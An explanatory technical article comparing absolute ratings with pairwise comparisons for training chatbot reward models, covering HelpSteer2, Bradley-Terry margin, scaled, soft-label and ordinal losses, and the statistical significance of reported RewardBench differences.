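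Workers also finished the comparison version of every task sooner, in 44% to 73% of the time they took on the version that asked for numbers. But the comparison version put the same items into pairs, so it probably needed about half as many answers, and a single comparison may have taken about as long as giving a single number. With chatbot responses, much of the work is reading, and an annotator has to read both responses before comparing them.

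### When comparisons give better estimates

Comparisons are less noisy than ratings, but each one contains less information, so they aren't necessarily better overall. A comparison has two possible outcomes, while a rating from 0 to 100 has 101. Shah and colleagues worked out how the two effects balance.

Suppose that d items each have a true quality, and people make n judgments in total, spread evenly. A rating is the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation s. In a comparison, a random error with standard deviation t shifts the difference between two true qualities, and the person picks whichever item then comes out ahead. In the first case, each item gets n/d ratings, and their average has this expected squared error:

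error from ratings = s² · d/n

For comparisons, the proof gives only a lower and an upper limit on the error of the best possible method:

a · t² · d/n ≤ error from comparisons ≤ b · t² · d/n

The numbers a and b depend on the range of true qualities and on t, but not on d or n. Since d/n appears in every term, it cancels when the two errors are compared:

- comparisons give better estimates if s² is greater than b · t²
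- ratings give better estimates if s² is less than a · t²

Once n is large enough for the formulas to hold, which format is better depends on how noisy ratings are relative to comparisons, given the range of quality. Collecting more judgments or adding more items doesn't change the answer.

The formulas don't give a practical threshold, however, because the two limits are far apart. With the constants that Shah and colleagues published in 2014, b is at least 80 and a is at most 0.0002. The proof therefore guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when the errors in ratings are about nine times as large as those in comparisons. For most realistic noise levels, it doesn't show which format is better. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. That is harder for chatbot responses, whose true quality is rarely known.

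They also estimated the true values for three tasks from the answers of five workers at a time. Using comparisons instead of numbers reduced the squared error from 0.33 to 0.17 for distances between cities and from 0.51 to 0.44 for piano notes. For spelling mistakes, the two formats were about equal (0.36 for comparisons, 0.35 for numbers). Comparisons put the items in a better order on all three tasks. But before measuring the errors, the team rescaled every set of estimates to the same range as the true values. This supplied the zero point and the unit that comparisons lack, so the test is weak evidence about which format is better for someone who needs scores on a fixed scale.

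The theory also assumes that people compare every pair of items equally often. In a typical reward-model dataset, people compare each response with only one other, so the formulas are at best a rough guide there.

### Separate ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) studied this question using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with the option of calling them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the team combined the judgments of three. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also did both tasks, for 42,000 pairs. The team showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed.

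The team then converted the ratings into choices and checked them against the direct comparisons. The two didn't match for 59.4% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of those that GPT-3.5 judged. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons didn't match for 50% of pairs.

These numbers suggest that the formats usually contradict each other, but most of the mismatches involve a tie:

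| Ratings and comparisons by people | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

If two responses both got a 5 but the workers slightly preferred one, the pair counts as a full mismatch, even though the labels are easy to reconcile. When both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same in about two thirds of cases.

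Some of the remaining disagreement arises because different people did the rating and the comparing, not because the format changed. To measure how often people disagree within one format, Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparison against the combined verdict of the other three, giving a full point for a match and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. The average was 62.7%. By the same scoring, the match between ratings and comparisons is 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%, so changing the format made about as much difference as asking another person. If format had no effect, the 63.1% should be somewhat higher, because it compares two combined labels and combining judgments removes noise. Format may well have a real effect, but it is much smaller than the 59% figure suggests.

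People don't always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it shows that a study of ratings and comparisons also needs to measure how consistently people repeat their answers within each format.

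Differences between people can't affect GPT-3.5's results, since one model gave both the ratings and the choices. The two gave opposite winners for only 8.9% of pairs. GPT-3.5 produced many more ties than people did, partly because it rated most responses a 5 or a 6.

### Why the winner sometimes changes

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagreed more often when two responses were close in quality. The two responses' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats produced the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they produced opposite winners. Workers who compared the responses also disagreed with each other more about the pairs with opposite winners. Ordinary noise would produce both results, because a small mistake can change which of two similar responses wins.

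To look for other causes, the team asked workers to explain their judgments of 50 pairs. In one pair, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, and neither response followed it. The workers who rated the responses listed the broken rules and gave the first response an overall score of 4 and the second a 2. But two of the three workers who compared the responses preferred the second. One liked that it had turned the task into a riddle and called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

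In another case, both responses were decent. The raters explained why each was good and gave them a 6 and a 7. The workers who compared them looked for small differences, and two of three chose the one rated 6. People plausibly check a single response against the instructions but notice the differences when they see two.

These examples don't show which qualities matter more in each format. In the fill-in-the-blank example, workers preferred the denser response when comparing but penalized it when rating. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which workers rate denser responses higher but favor accuracy when comparing.

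The team also tried a third format, in which the judge saw two responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. When converted into choices, these ratings did not match the separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. Both formats used the same scale, so the difference must come from seeing the responses together or from noise. Without a second round of separate ratings, we can't tell how much comes from each.

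### Reward models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues had too few human labels to train reward models, so they used 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5. They trained a regression model on the ratings and a Bradley-Terry model on the comparisons, leaving out ties, which were nearly half of the comparisons. Both reward models were versions of Alpaca-7B.

Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions. The team measured how often these picks beat answers by DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some human judges compared the two answers directly, and others rated each answer separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca-7B response:

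| Reward model | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Each model had a higher win rate than the other when people judged the picks in the format it had learned from. With 553 instructions, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about two points, so the 0.7-point gap under ratings could easily be due to chance. The 5.9-point gap under comparisons is less likely to be.

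The pattern is clearer in a second experiment, which used GPT-3.5 as the judge and RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, as the starting point for the reward models. It also included a Bradley-Terry model trained on ratings that the team had converted into choices:

| Training data | Loss | Win rate, judged by comparisons | Win rate, judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Squared error | 43.9% | 47.7% |
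| Ratings converted into choices | Bradley-Terry | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Direct comparisons | Bradley-Terry | 47.3% | 42.0% |

The last two models used the same loss, yet each did better when evaluated in the format its labels came from. This suggests that the labels matter more here than the loss. But GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the verdicts, so a reward model could do well by learning GPT-3.5's habits in one format. Human habits might not carry over as strongly. Still, the experiment shows that anyone who tests rating-trained models against pairwise-trained ones needs to know whether the judges rated or compared.

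### How HelpSteer2's annotators compared responses

NVIDIA's annotators, by contrast, compared the two responses to a prompt right after rating both, according to Wang and colleagues. They had seven options. Either response could be slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the seventh option was that neither response was valid. The team left out a tie option because it wanted annotators to look closely for differences instead of avoiding a choice.

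The guidelines told annotators to prioritize following the instructions when comparing responses, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Annotators were to use "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste. If two responses were equal in everything else, they were to prefer the shorter one.

Between three and five people compared most pairs. NVIDIA coded their answers from −3, for a much better first response, to 3, for a much better second one, and dropped the votes that neither response was valid. As with the ratings, it kept the three answers closest to one another, and it rounded their average to a whole number. Two filters followed:

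- NVIDIA removed 10% of pairs because the three closest answers still spanned more than two points. If four people answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points.
- It removed another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This happens, for example, when two people slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second.

This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

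Filtering also changed how reliable the annotators appear. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa for preferences was 0.489 for the original answers, 0.843 after NVIDIA dropped outlying answers and disputed pairs, and 0.878 after it dropped the pairs that averaged zero. The final figure is higher than the 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, but this doesn't show that people agree more when they compare, because the last filter affected kappa in two ways. It removed close contests, where annotators often chose opposite sides, which lowered the observed disagreement. It also left answers that were further from the middle of the scale, which raised the disagreement expected by chance. NVIDIA didn't remove middling helpfulness ratings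 in the same way. The earliest figures, 0.489 for preferences and 0.465 for helpfulness, are much closer together.

The annotators explained their preferences in writing, and a language model classified one explanation for each pair. Of these explanations, 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Only 5.9% mentioned friendliness, humor or other matters of style. Complexity therefore seems to have mattered little when people compared responses, even though it had a larger weight than helpfulness in the total score of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. However, people may not notice or admit everything that influences them.

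### Why HelpSteer2's two formats agree so well

In HelpSteer2, preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. When annotators strongly preferred one response, the ratings differed by three or four points in 93.4% of cases. But when the ratings were equal, annotators still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues take this last figure as evidence that comparisons reveal differences that a five-step scale hides. They are probably partly right, but the rule about shorter answers may have raised the figure. If three annotators find two responses equally helpful and all follow the rule, the dataset records a consistent preference for the shorter one.

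We can use the published percentages to sort HelpSteer2's pairs roughly as Bansal and colleagues sorted theirs. Helpfulness ratings were tied for 26.8% of pairs. About 12% of all pairs had tied ratings but an overall preference, and another 7.4% had different ratings but no overall preference.

| | Bansal and colleagues, human labels | HelpSteer2, before removal of pairs with no overall preference |
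|---|---|---|
| Tie in both formats | 13% | 15% |
| Tie in one format only | 45% | 20% |
| A winner in both formats | 42% | 66% |

In the first study, the response rated higher lost the direct comparison in 14% of pairs. Wang and colleagues don't report a figure for HelpSteer2, but a correlation of 0.90 means there can't have been many such pairs.

The 59% mismatch and the 0.90 correlation thus differ partly because they measure disagreement differently. A pair with equal ratings and a slight preference hardly lowers the correlation, but it counts as a complete mismatch in the other study. The responses differed too. In the mismatch study, Alpaca-7B wrote both responses in each pair, so they were often about equally good, while HelpSteer2's pairs always came from two different sources. Both teams combined several people's judgments, but only NVIDIA dropped outlying judgments and the most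 disputed pairs.

The largest difference is probably who gave the labels and when. NVIDIA's annotators rated two responses and compared them in one sitting. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, if only to avoid contradicting themselves. The comparison can also affect the ratings. An annotator who thinks both responses deserve a 3 but sees that one is better can give that one a 4.

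HelpSteer2's ratings are therefore not purely absolute. This might also help explain why they hardly cluster by prompt, while those in the first HelpSteer dataset do, though nobody has tested this explanation. If annotators use the scale to separate two responses, the two ratings will differ more than if different people had rated each response alone.

The same people gave HelpSteer2's ratings and its preferences, and they saw the responses side by side. Comparing a reward model trained on the ratings with one trained on the preferences therefore can't show how well a reward model would learn from ratings by people who had seen only one response.

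## How can a pairwise model learn how much better a response is?

HelpSteer2's annotators recorded whether the response they preferred was slightly better, better or much better, but the plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response they preferred. A pair in which one response avoids a dangerous medical error made by the other enters training in the same form as a pair in which one response is only laid out more neatly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ignoring strength of preference as the most common practice, even when annotators have recorded it, and notes that no method of using it has become standard.

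Strength labels give information about the distance between two scores, which a single vote per pair can't determine. They also show which choices are likely to be reliable. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, found that Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of the pairs in which they called one response "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better or unsure". The annotators also agreed with each other more often about the clearer pairs.

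### A margin or a multiplier

Let d be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, and let m be the strength label, coded as 1, 2 or 3. The plain loss and two modified versions are:

plain loss = −log σ(d)

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(d)

Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2. It subtracts m from the lead before calculating the loss, so a response labelled much better has to lead by 3 points to get the loss that a tie gets in the plain version. Wang and colleagues moved m outside the logarithm, which has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the training data three times. They calculated all three losses for several cases:

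| Predicted gap d | Labelled strength m | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the model puts the responses in the right order but underestimates the difference. The margin loss is 2.13, the same as in the fourth row, where the order is wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that such a high loss on a correct prediction could push the model away from that prediction. The scaled loss stays below 1 for the correct predictions they considered. For the severe mistake in the last row, it is about 50% higher than the margin loss.

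However, training responds to the slope of a loss and not to its height. The slope shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart:

plain push = σ(−d)

margin push = σ(m − d)

scaled push = m σ(−d)

For a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the margin push is 0.88 and the scaled push is 0.81. The two losses therefore have almost the same effect on this pair, although one is more than twice as high as the other. Both pushes are always positive, so neither loss directly moves a correctly ordered pair back towards the wrong order. The margin can do so indirectly, because all pairs share the network's weights.

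The losses differ more at the extremes. If the model gets a "much better" pair badly wrong, with a gap of −3, the margin push is 1.00 and the scaled push is 2.86. If the gap is 3 in the right direction, the margin push is still 0.50, but the scaled push is only 0.14. A margin therefore trains the model to keep widening the gap in strongly labelled pairs after it has ordered them correctly, while a multiplier makes it correct its mistakes on those pairs first.

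The multiplier can also change which response wins. In the earlier example of ten near-identical pairs, the shorter answer won seven times and the longer one three, and the plain loss put the shorter answer 0.85 ahead. If the seven preferences were slight and the three were strong, the scaled loss gives the longer answer a total weight of 9 against 7, and the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores 0.25 higher. This is reasonable if one strong preference should outweigh two weak ones, which the developer decided by choosing the codes 1, 2 and 3.

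Neither version determines how far apart two responses' scores should be when all votes favor the same response. Even if everyone calls that response only slightly better, both losses keep falling as its score lead grows.

In Meta's experiments, the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. It also moved scores towards two extremes, and a larger margin moved them further. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of scores. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew. This may be because a network trained on many more pairs can use how often similar responses win to learn how much better one response is than another. Meta still removed pairs with similar responses before training.

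### Soft labels

A third method replaces the certain label "A won" with a probability p that depends on the strength:

soft-label loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trace this version to a 2024 paper on Apple's language models and give example probabilities for four levels of strength. The formula is the same as the one for a pair on which a share p of people prefer A, so the best gap is again log( p / (1 − p) ):

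| Strength | Probability p | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.9 |

Unlike the margin and scaled losses, the soft-label loss rises if the gap between the two scores becomes too wide, so each label corresponds to a specific gap. But the developer made up the probabilities that determine those gaps. The method also treats the strength of a preference as if it were the share of people who hold it. If two answers differ only by a typo, most people would call the clean one slightly better, and a soft label of 0.75 would understate how many prefer it.

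In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest using the annotation guidelines to give labels a numerical meaning. Annotators would learn that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. But they would then have to estimate other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

If graded labels are right on average, they reduce the noise in the training data. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, and annotators use one of three sets of labels, where 1 means that A is better:

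| Labels available | Labels given | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 from 80%, 0 from 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 | 0.8 from everyone | 0.8 | 0 |

The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so with unlimited data all three sets lead to the same reward model. With limited data, the finer labels are closer to the true share, so the model has less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise in a dataset of a given size. Graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones if both have the correct average. The proof doesn't quantify the benefit.

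They tested the prediction with two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, in five training runs per setting. A much larger reward model supplied the true probabilities, from which they generated binary, three-level and five-level labels. The Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The Gemma model's accuracy was 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%, respectively. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were less than half a point.

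This shows that the mathematics works when its assumption is true, because the team built the labels to have the right averages, which human labels may not have. Finer labels also passed on more of what the large reward model had learned, and that model ranked first on RewardBench at the time.

Soft labels can also include ties, with p = 0.5. Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about one point for both Gemma and Llama. On RewardBench, the same change added 1.7 points for Gemma and almost nothing for Llama. When all the training pairs were ties, both models did worse than guessing, because a model can then fit the data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

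### Learning where one strength level ends and the next begins

All three methods need a developer to choose numbers for the strength levels. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn these numbers during training. They apply ordinal regression to d, which here is the score of response A minus that of response B. HelpSteer2's scale runs from −3 to 3, where 3 now means that A is much better. Six thresholds divide the possible values of d into seven intervals, one for each level.

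The model assumes that an annotator perceives the true difference d plus a random error with a logistic distribution, and reports the level whose interval contains the result. The probability of a level is then:

P(level) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

For the two outermost levels, the missing threshold is plus or minus infinity. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A leads by 2 points:

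| Label | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 3 | 27% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 35% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20% |
| No preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 11% |
| B better, at any strength | below −0.5 | 8% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's label. If the label is "slightly better", the loss is 1.63 at a gap of 2 and 1.41 at a gap of 1, the middle of that label's interval, so the model learns to narrow a gap of 2. Training also adjusts the thresholds, so they can fit how annotators use the labels, for example if they use "better" for a wide range of differences and "slightly better" for a narrow one.

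Without a further constraint, scores and thresholds can grow together without limit. Suppose a pair labelled "slightly better" has a score gap of 1, between thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5. The model gives that label a probability of 24%. Doubling every score and threshold leaves the pair in the same interval but raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution minimizes the loss if every training pair already falls in its correct interval. Pairs in the wrong interval counteract this growth, because their loss increases with the scale, but a large network can fit most of its training data, leaving few such pairs.

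The remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × (sum of the squared thresholds)

λ is a positive constant. The penalty limits the thresholds directly and the scores indirectly, because the gap between two scores has to stay near the interval for its label. When the team trained on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's 2025 successor to HelpSteer2, the thresholds and scores kept growing with λ = 0 but settled with λ = 0.1 or 1.

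Afsharrad and colleagues tried three versions. The symmetric version requires the thresholds for preferring B to mirror those for preferring A, so it learns only three numbers. The asymmetric version learns all six thresholds. The all-threshold version drops the probability formula and adds up a logistic penalty for every threshold. Each penalty is small if d is on the correct side of the threshold and large otherwise.

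### Which loss orders responses best?

The team trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. These are the average RewardBench scores, in percent:

| Data | Base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Symmetric ordinal | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 82.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
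| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr-7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral-7B | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr-7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 67.4 |

The symmetric version scores highest in three of the six configurations, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. The scaled loss scores highest in both Mistral configurations, and soft labels do in the remaining one. Averaged over all six, the symmetric version scores 78.5%, the scaled loss 76.8%, the margin loss 75.4% and soft labels 73.8%. The asymmetric version, which has extra thresholds and isn't shown in the table, did worse than the symmetric one in five configurations.

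On RM-Bench, a test with subtler errors and more variation in style, the symmetric version had the highest total in four configurations. The margin loss scored highest with Mistral on HelpSteer3, and the all-threshold version scored highest with Llama on HelpSteer2. The symmetric version is therefore the best single choice in these experiments, but it is not reliably the best for any particular base model.

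Chance may account for some of these differences, since the team used one random seed throughout. Their own test of noisy labels gives an idea of how large the effect of chance could be. They took a share of HelpSteer2's training labels and moved each up or down one level at random, then trained the symmetric Llama model again:

| Share of labels moved | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% |
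| 50% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 84.6% |

The model did best when every label had been moved by one level, possibly because such a move never reverses a preference. It can turn a slight preference into none, but it leaves the direction of stronger ones intact. Afsharrad and colleagues instead credit the thresholds with absorbing a systematic bias, but moves up and down were equally likely, so there was little consistent bias to absorb. When they replaced half of the labels with random ones, which reverses many preferences, the RewardBench score fell to 75.7%. The score may therefore depend mostly on the direction of the labels, though it may also vary by several points from run to run.

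The six-way comparison also doesn't include a plain Bradley-Terry model, so it can't show how much strength labels add. Wang and colleagues used a much larger base model and found that the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5% on RewardBench, while the scaled loss scored 92.7%.

### Predicting strength, and the size of mistakes

RewardBench ignores the distance between two scores, so Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether their model could predict the strength label itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 with the symmetric loss and with each of the three simpler ones. The simpler models have no thresholds, so the team froze their scores and fitted thresholds afterwards on the training pairs. These are the results for 448 test pairs:

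| Loss | Average error in levels | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ordinal | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Soft labels | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Margin | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Scaled | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |

The ordinal model is clearly ahead of the three simpler models, but all three did worse than a model that always predicted "no preference" would. Based on the distribution of preferences that Wang and colleagues published for HelpSteer2, such a model would be wrong by about 1.4 levels on average and exactly right for 22% of pairs.

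Overfitting is a likely cause. The margin model's average error was 0.99 levels on the training pairs and 2.18 on the test pairs. All the models went through the training data five times, and Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass made their Bradley-Terry models overfit. Thresholds that suit the large gaps in memorized pairs won't suit the gaps in new ones. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test of whether a model has to learn them during training.

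The ordinal model did better on HelpSteer3, where it predicted about 55% of validation labels exactly and 85% within one level.

The team's other test measured the size of the models' mistakes on RewardBench. A plain Bradley-Terry model scored the worse response higher 433 times, by 3.83 points on average and by up to about 20. The symmetric ordinal model did so 282 times, by 0.50 points on average and by up to about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model makes its mistakes on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence.

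Rescaling a model's scores changes the size of its mistakes but not their number. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while the plain loss keeps pushing scores apart. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average mistake to 0.50 without changing the order of any pair. In both models the largest mistake is about five times the average, as we would expect if the main difference were the scale. The team reports only the mistakes, but to show that the ordinal model's are smaller in a useful sense, it would have to compare each model's mistakes with the score gaps in the pairs that model ordered correctly.

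The raw sizes do matter if someone reads the scores as probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 3.83 means a 98% chance that people prefer the response, so the plain model was badly overconfident. A developer could correct much of this overconfidence by rescaling the model's scores after training. In reinforcement learning, changing β would have the same effect as rescaling.

### Strength from response times and agreement

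The time annotators take to choose could indicate how strong their preference is, because people usually choose faster when one option is clearly better. Annotators may then not need to state the strength themselves. But a fast annotator may answer a hard question sooner than a slow one answers an easy question, and longer texts take longer to read.

*ResponseRank* presents a method that compares response times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps. For two comparisons with gaps d₁ and d₂, where the first was faster, the model assigns this probability to the observed order:

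P = e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)

The first fraction is the chance that comparison 1 ranks first, and the second is the chance that comparison 2 ranks above an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. The comparison with zero rewards the model for scoring the preferred response higher. If a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to e^d / (e^d + 1), or σ(d), the plain Bradley-Terry model.

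Suppose two choices have reward gaps of 2 and 1. The loss is 0.72 if the larger gap belongs to the faster choice and 1.53 if it belongs to the slower one. The plain loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it uses only which response was preferred. The method uses only the order of the response times, so it doesn't have to assume that a choice made in half the time reflects twice the preference.

On artificial data with simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as a plain Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well. It failed with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. Those annotators also had to rate how strongly they preferred a response, judge several qualities and explain their choices, which probably hid any link between response time and strength of preference.

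The team tried two other signals on MultiPref, with 30 training runs each. Ranking comparisons by whether annotators had called their preference slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking them by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points. The reward model trained with the agreement signal also matched the plain one on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs.

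The weak result for stated strength is inconclusive because the labels had only two levels and few groups contained a useful mix of them. The gain from agreement fits the theory better, since the Bradley-Terry model derives its distances from how often people agree. However, measuring agreement requires several judgments of every pair, and a developer who has them could instead use the share of votes directly as a soft label. The experiment on MultiPref didn't include that simpler alternative.

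### Distances without levels

Every loss in this section depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the prompt offset still cancels. In the earlier example of good tax answers and bad chess answers, an annotator might call the first answer slightly better in both pairs. Shared thresholds then make a one-point gap mean the same thing for both prompts, but they can't show that both chess answers are bad.

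*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by labelling individual responses as good, normal or bad. The reward model predicts a probability for each step of a rating scale, and training moves the probability into the upper part of the scale for good responses and into the lower part for bad ones. Across four sizes of base model, the labels changed the average result on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and 0.7 points. The small effect is not surprising, because benchmarks that compare answers to the same prompt can't measure whether the scores are at the right level. The labels are absolute ratings on a three-step scale, so the pairwise model learns the levels of its scores from rating data.

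## Which kind did better when both learned from the same responses?

In the experiment with the largest base model, a regression model and a Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer2 scored almost the same on RewardBench. A later study repeated the comparison with 40 smaller base models, and the regression models scored 13 points higher on average. Poor training of the pairwise models probably caused much of that gap. A 2026 experiment that tuned both methods equally found a smaller gap.

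### One large model, trained both ways

Wang and colleagues started every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024. Their regression models learned from HelpSteer2's ratings, either for all five attributes or for helpfulness alone. Their Bradley-Terry models learned from the preferences that the same annotators had given for the same responses, using the plain, margin or scaled loss. No model in this part of the experiment learned from both kinds of label. These are the RewardBench scores, in percent:

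| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | **93.0** | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |

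The best regression model, the helpfulness model, scores 0.3 points higher than the best Bradley-Terry model and 1.5 points higher than the plain Bradley-Terry model. Most of the plain model's deficit comes from harder chat and safety, where it scores about four points lower than the helpfulness model. In reasoning, it scores two points higher than the helpfulness model and has the highest score of all five models.

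The two kinds of model differ most clearly on harder chat, where both regression models score above 84% and the Bradley-Terry models range from 78.5% to 83.5%. This category is also the closest to the work of HelpSteer2's annotators, who had to tell a good general answer from a slightly better one. On ordinary chat, where one answer is plainly worse, the Bradley-Terry models are slightly ahead.

The team trained models on the annotators' written explanations to write out a comparison of both responses, and these scored 88.1%. A version trained to output only the number of the better response scored 90.0%. So the two methods that score each response separately did better than the one that compares responses directly, even though the RewardBench task is to compare responses.

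Wang and colleagues conclude from the 0.3-point difference that the data format and the training method don't matter much. They think it matters more that training makes full use of the information in the labels, which for pairwise choices means using the strength of each preference.

### Could chance explain the differences?

RewardBench has a limited number of test pairs, so a reward model's score depends partly on which pairs happen to be in it. If a model gets a share p of n pairs right, the standard error of that share, the typical size of this chance variation, is:

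standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the helpfulness model, this gives:

| Category | Test pairs | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 97.2% | 0.9 points |
| Harder chat | 456 | 84.2% | 1.7 points |
| Safety | 740 | 94.6% | 0.8 points |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 95.8% | 0.5 points |

The overall score is the average of the four categories, so its standard error is a quarter of the square root of the summed squares:

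¼ √( 0.9² + 1.7² + 0.8² + 0.5² ) ≈ 0.5 points

The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error, about 0.8 points if their mistakes are unrelated. The actual error is smaller because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Either way, a difference of 0.3 points is too small to interpret. In harder chat, the helpfulness model got only about three more of the 456 pairs right than the scaled model.

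With a standard error of 0.8, the result is compatible with anything from a 1.8-point advantage for regression to a 1.2-point advantage for scaled Bradley-Terry, so it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The models get 7% of pairs wrong, so a 1.8-point difference would be about a quarter of their mistakes.

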